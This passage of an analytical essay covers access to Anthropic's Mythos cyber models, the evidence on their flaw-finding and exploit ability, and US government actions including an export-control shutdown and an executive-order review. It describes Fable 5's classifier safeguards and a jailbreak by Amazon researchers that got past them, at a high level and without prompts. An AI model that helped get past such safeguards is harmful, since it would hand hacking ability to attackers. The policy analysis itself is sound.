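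A different test by Carlini and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They ran each model once on about 7,000 parts of roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure it could cause. Mythos gained full control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gained full control of none. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but it could be enough for a patient attacker. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and few outsiders had the access to the model they would need to repeat it.

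### Eight small models and one old flaw

One of Anthropic's showcase findings was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight small or cheap models tested found it too. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens. Fort works for AISLE, a start-up with its own system for finding flaws, so he has a commercial interest in showing that nobody needs Mythos.

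The eight models had a much easier task than Mythos, which had started with the whole program. Fort gave each of them only the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which value came from outside, and asked for a security assessment. Most of the work in finding a flaw is working out where to look, and Fort had already done that for them.

A reader then suggested also testing the repaired code. Fort ran six of the models on it three times each. Only one correctly identified the code as fixed in all three runs, and three wrongly flagged it as vulnerable every time. A model that flagged all code as vulnerable would have scored perfectly on Fort's first test. Fort added these results to his article, and he argues that they show why the system around a model, which filters out such mistakes, matters so much.

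Results on the OpenBSD flaw varied by model. One open model in Fort's test identified the whole problem, and another found nothing wrong with the code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a similar test by the company Vidoc, in which Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

Sceptics often cited Fort's test. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted it, and objects that the small models had been given detailed hints. In the discussion below the essay, Fort replied that AISLE matches and sometimes surpasses Mythos at finding unknown flaws in real projects. By April AISLE had used a mixture of models to find more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 projects. This record is better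 evidence than the test for his view that a good system built on ordinary models can find many flaws. But Fort says his experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish.

Anthropic largely conceded the point about discovery in its May update, where it said that many models on general sale could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. On the same day, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. The April report had already made the same comparison of exploits, so this wasn't an excuse invented after the criticism. The claim that the model is dangerous is strongest on exploits and weakest on the discovery of flaws, which Anthropic put at the top of its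 announcement.

### Safety, sales or a shortage of chips

Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos for about two months, until it released Fable 5, the version with added safeguards, on 9 June. It also gave away credits. In exchange, some of the world's largest companies used its most expensive model in their security work. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were also sales channels, because they offered the model to other members through their cloud services.

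Ottenheimer calls the credits a "reverse sales pitch" because only the $4 million in donations was money and the rest was free use of Anthropic's product. He is right that credits worth $100 million at list price probably cost Anthropic less than that to provide, and that a free trial is a normal way to win customers. But the credits used computing power that Anthropic could have sold to someone else.

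Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve Mythos Preview to the public anyway. *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, an anonymous web summary, says the *Financial Times* reported that computing shortages delayed a wider release. That is weak support on its own, but it fits with Anthropic's rationing of Fable 5 in the summer, which the company openly attributed to limited capacity.

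If Anthropic was short of chips, it may have lost little by keeping Mythos from the public, but a shortage would not explain whom it chose. A company with too few chips can raise the price or open a waiting list without considering how many people would suffer if a customer's code failed. The first group of partners, mostly rich companies with widely used software, fits either explanation. The June group fits the safety explanation somewhat better, since water and healthcare organisations are less obvious buyers of the most expensive model on the market.

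Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Some of the publicity was accidental, because a draft blog post about the model leaked before the launch through human error and a badly configured website. But Anthropic then published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before done this for a model it wasn't selling. Critics can call the card an advertisement, but Ottenheimer found the 4.4% figure in it, and a company interested only in publicity would have had good reason to leave that figure out.

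Ottenheimer's most serious charge is "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic and its partners were positioning themselves to write the rules for everyone else. Anthropic did invite other AI companies to help set industry standards. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, which a company intent on keeping control would be unlikely to propose. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making either statement, so the charge can't be settled until there are rules to examine.

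Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute by publishing records that it presumably has:

- **Computing capacity in April.** If it had none to spare, the restriction cost it little and tells outsiders little about its motives.
- **The organisations it turned down, with reasons.** A pattern of rejecting important but poor applicants would suggest a sales strategy.
- **Test results for its safeguards, week by week.** Anthropic had said that better safeguards were what would allow a general release.

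The third would be the most useful, because the timing looks odd. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5. The work may have been almost finished, as the company had said in late May that it expected a release within weeks. But its Glasswing announcements had not said how robust the safeguards had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had reached the standard or Anthropic had lowered it.

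Concern about safety still seems the most likely main reason for the restriction. Anthropic had evidence of danger that a government institute partly confirmed, and it widened access in an order that made sense for defence. Nobody outside the company can say how much it sacrificed by restricting access.

### Who should have chosen

The best argument for letting Anthropic choose who got access is that someone had to choose quickly. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A public body that started in April by consulting on selection criteria might have used up much of that head start before any defender got access. Anthropic also knew better than anyone what the model could do, and the large software makers know their own code. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, hundreds of millions of people benefit without having to apply for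 access.

Smaller organisations benefited less from this arrangement. Brett Goldstein argued in the *New York Times* that the model put individuals and small teams at a disadvantage. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing's 200 members were one in a thousand of that group. A hospital or town council benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but nobody outside will check the software it wrote itself.

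An organisation also has to install the repairs, and a published repair can show attackers what was wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos publicly known flaws in Windows and Firefox. The model produced its first demonstration attack on Windows within 31 minutes. If attackers have a similar model, an organisation that takes weeks to update its computers could therefore be worse off for a while after a large vendor fixes a flaw. Giving the vendor early access does not speed up the organisation's own updates.

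Anthropic's choice also affected competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and as launch partners they could use Mythos before rivals that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic may have had good reasons to start with them, since many organisations depend on their products, but rivals had no way to test those reasons. Anthropic's announcements in April and June mention no appeal against a refusal and no outside body that reviewed the choices. Researchers at Stanford had earlier proposed a neutral board for such decisions.

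Anthropic discussed the model with US officials before and after the launch, and the White House objected to wider access. But these talks were private and included nobody who had been refused access. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under published terms, which is fairer than waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

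A developer's speed and knowledge justify letting it make the first selection in an emergency, but they are much weaker grounds for letting it make later ones. By June, Anthropic had had two months to give someone else responsibility for the criteria, or at least for complaints, and it was selecting 150 more members itself.

Selecting members also did not keep everyone else out. Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that a few unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, so defenders had the model to themselves for a few hours at most. Vetting a programme's members does not cover everyone who can reach the system, because each added organisation brings more staff, suppliers and accounts. Anthropic could at least shut intruders out, because the model was a hosted service.

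### Whether the head start worked

According to Anthropic, Glasswing members found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic did not publish a total for how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed, and such figures are hard to check because unfixed flaws are kept confidential.

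The information is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately and for which it publishes a running count. The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
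| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover every Claude model that Anthropic used for this work, not only Mythos Preview. They are also less precise than they look. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell between October and November because the company had found duplicates and stopped counting them. A flaw counts as fixed when the maintainers publish a repair, whether or not anyone installs it, but Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

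In May Anthropic reasonably explained the low number of repairs by noting that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that most of that time had yet to pass. This no longer explained much by November, because the 90 days had run out in August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 repairs were for those 1,596 flaws, about three in five of the flaws would still have had no known repair.

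Human labor limited how quickly flaws could be fixed, because people had to reproduce each one, judge how serious it was, write a report and design a repair that didn't break anything. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates or not worth fixing, and many were real flaws that nobody had had time to report. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings directly, without the same independent check, which left the checking to them. Several maintainers had already told the company in May that they were overwhelmed, and some had asked it to slow down.

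Outsiders had trouble tracking even the flaws that were fixed. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its public ledger, the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck found 27 fixed flaws listed there, although Anthropic had spoken of 88 published security advisories. Advisories and fixed flaws are different things, and one flaw can have two advisories, but outsiders could not reconcile the numbers. By November the ledger covered 733 advisories and similar records.

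A comparison in the May update does more to weaken the case for a restricted model. Anthropic had recently begun selling Claude Security, a tool that companies use to scan their own code. In three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's open-source work had led to 97 known repairs by then. The two groups of flaws may have differed a lot in severity, and Anthropic points out that businesses can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. Still, giving a generally available model to people with the time and authority to make repairs did more visible good than sending a more capable model's reports to people without that time or authority.

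The head start therefore worked best for organisations like Mozilla, which had paid engineers and could fix 271 flaws in a single release. Those repairs were valuable, and they would probably have come later, or after an attack, if Anthropic had released Mythos to everybody in April. The gain for open-source software was much smaller, and competitors were catching up in the meantime. Anthropic could have foreseen some of this, since its own researchers wrote at the launch that fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fixed. It promised $100 million for running the model, which can help to write repairs but mostly produces more findings, and $4 million for the people who had to deal with those findings.

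## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the US government orders access cut off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that kept it from helping with hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards, went only to vetted users, at first the Glasswing members who already had Mythos Preview. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

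### Withholding an ability instead of a model

The April restriction had blocked harmless uses of Mythos Preview along with dangerous ones. In June Anthropic began screening requests as well as customers. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. Flagged requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biologists, which would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those against hacking.

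Most customers therefore got nearly the whole model, and Anthropic could sell to the entire market while withholding the ability it considered most dangerous. A developer that can withhold one ability has a weaker case for withholding an entire model on safety grounds. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, though Axios noted that Fable still cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

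The drawback is that safety depends entirely on the classifiers. An outsider had to get into somebody's account to use Mythos Preview, whereas anyone with a Fable subscription can already reach the powerful model and needs only a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that gets past the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive to find. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

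Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin annoys programmers and blocks much of biologists' ordinary work, but it means that a jailbreak may unlock only something harmless. Anthropic would call such a jailbreak minor, but the person who finds it may well be alarmed to see the model do something Anthropic said it would refuse to do.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

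Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the two days before the shutdown, mostly from unnamed sources. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

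One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's side, the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality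 in real time, so it cut everyone off.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted a complete shutdown and used export control because it would force one. No public document proves this, but both sides agree that officials had asked Anthropic to pull Fable altogether before Lutnick sent a letter about foreigners.

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Egypt Independent's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026). More than 100 US companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to a source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, the department withdrew the licence requirement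 for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials worried mainly about unvetted users. Their reason for stopping Mythos 5 at all is less clear. Amazon had found a weakness in Fable's hacking safeguards, but Anthropic had already removed those safeguards from Mythos 5. The order also left out Mythos Preview, although Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to it or only somewhat stronger in most cases.

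### Two accounts of the reason

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the administration's side on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He said the jailbreak was serious because it made a cyberweapon usable.

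In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but of the readers quoted by name, she is the closest to independent.

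Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that the government also suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models (S&P Global, 2026).

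| Disputed point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to act? | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable | Officials allowed 90 minutes and gave no details | No public record of the calls |
| How dangerous was the jailbreak? | It opened up a cyberweapon | It allowed routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | Anthropic's description of Amazon's report, and Moussouris's opinion |
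| Did a Chinese group use it? | Unnamed sources say officials suspected so | The White House never raised it in talks about the jailbreak | No published evidence |
| Who assessed the risk? | The government, independently | The order rested on Amazon's report | No published government assessment |

The two accounts of the calls conflict less than they seem to. Amodei could have heard a verbal description of the jailbreak, judged it minor and declined to pull the model, and an official could fairly have reported that as a refusal. The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

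Anthropic's later evidence on that point mostly helps its case. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and that several less capable ones found them all. It also discloses that Fable had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's 12 June statement had not mentioned this, and an official reading Amazon's report would surely have noticed it. But every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them, since the other models are publicly available.

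Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also refuses more harmless programming requests. So it could make the repair Sacks wanted, though almost certainly not in 90 minutes. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the body Kessler cited as the government's source of expertise thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. CAISI's own account would be better evidence, because Anthropic was writing just as it settled its dispute with the government.

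### An export that never leaves the server

Export controls let the US government require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The controls also cover "deemed exports", in which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country.

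BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Lawyers call such a letter an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was broader, applying to all foreigners anywhere in the world.

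Lutnick cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it does not obviously justify cutting off users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Leeds. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant.

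More fundamentally, it isn't clear that anyone had exported anything, because Fable's weights stay on the server. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

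The first of the government's two replies is that access to a model makes distillation possible, and so transfers some of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule covers only the source code, even though engineers can, with effort, work back to it from the finished program.

Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that an answer itself might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This argument is more promising for the government, but it would justify blocking only those answers. To ban every use of the model, the government would also need to prove that Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to stop such answers, a factual question the two sides disputed. The letter also restricted the models themselves, without singling out any kind of answer.

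Rozenshtein thinks controlling the weights would fit the law best, because the weights are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so such a control would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic had less than a day's warning of the order, and Lutnick gave no reasons for it in the letter. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would last until BIS changed or cancelled it, and that Anthropic could meanwhile apply to BIS for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need their approval and that the departments had not reviewed this one.

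Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the order before it ended, so the department can make the same legal claim about the next model.

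### Speed, secrecy and due process

The case for sudden action is fairly strong for the first day or two. If a jailbreak unlocks a model's hacking abilities, many of its users could try it, and a public explanation would help them find it. Public consultation on a new rule would take far too long to prevent this. Officials also could not rely on Anthropic's word, since it loses money while Fable is unavailable. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can restore access after a false alarm, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

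This argument weakens with time. Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm a day to users and defenders, and an attack would do 200. The shutdown is worth it while Fable adds more than half a percentage point to the daily chance of an attack. An official with an alarming, unchecked report could reasonably put the added risk above that. If a few days of testing then show that cheaper public models can do the same things, Fable adds much less risk, and the official should lift the order even if the overall risk of an attack remains high.

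Anthropic wanted the government to have a power of this kind. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts two days before the letter arrived. He also thought the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objects to the lack of that protection. He is inclined to believe the officials who saw the security briefings, and concedes that an export control can gain time. But he says the government published no threshold for acting, gave no technical findings, and allowed no challenge or independent review. He wants all four, along with written reasons.

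He is less convincing when he argues that the shutdown did not improve safety because the ability had already spread. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, only one fewer than Mythos Preview initially managed, but the newer version of Mythos Preview had already scored higher. He also mentions the open models that Chinese developers released that week, but acknowledges that none of this proves they match Mythos.

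More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, argued in an open letter that similar abilities were available elsewhere, so the shutdown took tools away from defenders without removing the danger. Their argument is strongest for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to defenders.

Anthropic had to know about the weakness to repair it, so secrecy was a poor reason to tell the company nothing, even if it may have justified telling the public nothing. Without delaying the shutdown, the government could have sent Anthropic a confidential explanation with the letter, let the order expire after a week unless officials renewed it with evidence, and had a judge with security clearance check that evidence.

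Officials also gave different conditions for ending the order. Sacks said a repair would be enough, but another official had told Axios that the model must stay locked until the government's own national security apparatus "is hardened", perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could work on the repair but could do little about the government's defences.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also discourage companies from being transparent with the government. Anthropic had let US and British government testers examine Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the US government ordered access cut off within days. CEPA describes the government as having "cleared" Fable before launch, but Axios reported only that the government did not object, and nobody had agreed what an official clearance would involve.

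The industry had no common scale for judging jailbreaks either. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion. A public scale would still have given both sides specific criteria to argue about, but a company should not have the final say over the wording of a scale that will be used to judge its own products.

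### The dispute with the Pentagon

Governments can have mixed motives too, and the US government had been fighting Anthropic for months. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that President Trump responded in February by announcing a government blacklist. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which stopped the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued and a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

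Some people therefore saw the June order as further punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this reading by writing, after the shutdown, that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. His remark is good evidence of hostility, but it is weak evidence about the order because a different department issued it. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the administration had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials said no other model reached Mythos's level, but they published no measurements to support this.

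The strongest evidence against retaliation is that the episode began with a warning from Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had money to lose from a shutdown. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, but he would have done so even if there were one.

The settlement is also evidence against the idea that the government used the order as leverage to win concessions on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic publicly promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. The published commitments include nothing about surveillance or autonomous weapons, though private terms could exist.

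On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic was therefore not the only company the government tried to restrict, but it received an order that carried criminal penalties. According to Sacks, Anthropic had also received a request first and turned it down.

On this evidence, a real security worry probably prompted the order. The feud may have affected what happened next, since officials on better terms with Anthropic might have given it the weekend to fix the problem. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether he was looking at "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

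Other developers had to take the order seriously, whatever the reason for it. An official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. No law required this, but in practice developers now needed official consent, which a person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime". In July, Kessler was asked what would make the next company cooperate with the voluntary review that Trump had set up by executive order in June. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

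## Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6: a voluntary review that decides access

The voluntary review that members of Congress raised with Kessler comes from an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Under the order, developers may show the government their most capable models before release, but they don't need a licence to release them. Yet before the end of June, OpenAI was holding back a finished model because officials had asked it to.

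### The order step by step

Trump had called off an earlier signing in May. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft would have asked developers for their models up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico. The final order cut this to 30 days, and the post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* describes the two texts as otherwise almost the same.

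Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. Three agencies lead the work: the Treasury; the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

| Step | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
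| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | A classified process for measuring how well models can hack | Which tests, and what score counts as dangerous |
| Designation | The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | Whether a developer can tell in advance that its model will count |
| Government access | The developer lets officials use a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it | When the 30 days begin, and what happens if officials find a danger |
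| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Who qualifies, and how long they have the model to themselves |
| Public release | No provision | Whether officials have any say over the date |

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the review.

Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. CBS News and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* both wrongly describe them as the time before a general release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no time limit on the next stage, so a developer and the government could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. A developer that wanted to sell to everyone would have little reason to agree to this unless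 it feared the consequences of refusing.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what officials may do under section 3, so the Commerce Department was still free to use export controls against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced into the review could not sue under the clause.

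Other parts of the order concern defence. CISA had 30 days to issue guidance to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing had mostly left out small organisations like these. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

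### Testing without a veto

Government testers could already examine models before release. The body now called CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

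Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need these versions because safeguards hide part of what a model can do. But the testing came with no power to block a release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, but that the reviews would probably influence how and when models came out.

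The June order gave the lead to the NSA and its two partner agencies, which need only consult CAISI's parent body. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls having an intelligence agency evaluate commercial products a significant choice (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The NSA knows a lot about hacking but publishes very little. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). If so, outsiders lost their main official US check on what developers say about their own models.

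### GPT-5.6 waits 13 days

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Sol is the most capable of the model's three versions. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's shutdown. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, then asked the company to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

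The source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The government published no findings, but OpenAI's own results give this some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below "Critical", the highest level of danger in its own safety rules.

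On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 unnamed companies access to GPT-5.6. It wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) and AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. According to Axios, OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

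Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning open access. In its announcement, OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners, and said it should not become "the long-term default". The company agreed to the request because it thought this was the best way to get to a broad release within weeks.

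Later in the same announcement, OpenAI cites its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's account, because if OpenAI wanted to phase the release anyway, the government's request changed little for the company. Altman's account is easier to believe. He had no obvious reason to invent a complaint about officials whose support he still needed, whereas a company always has some reason to present a forced delay as caution.

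OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The Commerce Department had approved the release after further testing, according to an Axios report cited in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Nobody has said publicly what the tests found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Officials may have used the 13 days to catch a problem or protect their own networks, or the delay may have achieved nothing.

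Officials were improvising because the framework did not exist yet. The reports name two White House offices and the Commerce Department, although the order gives the lead to other agencies. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected: "No law. No process. No oversight."

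### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

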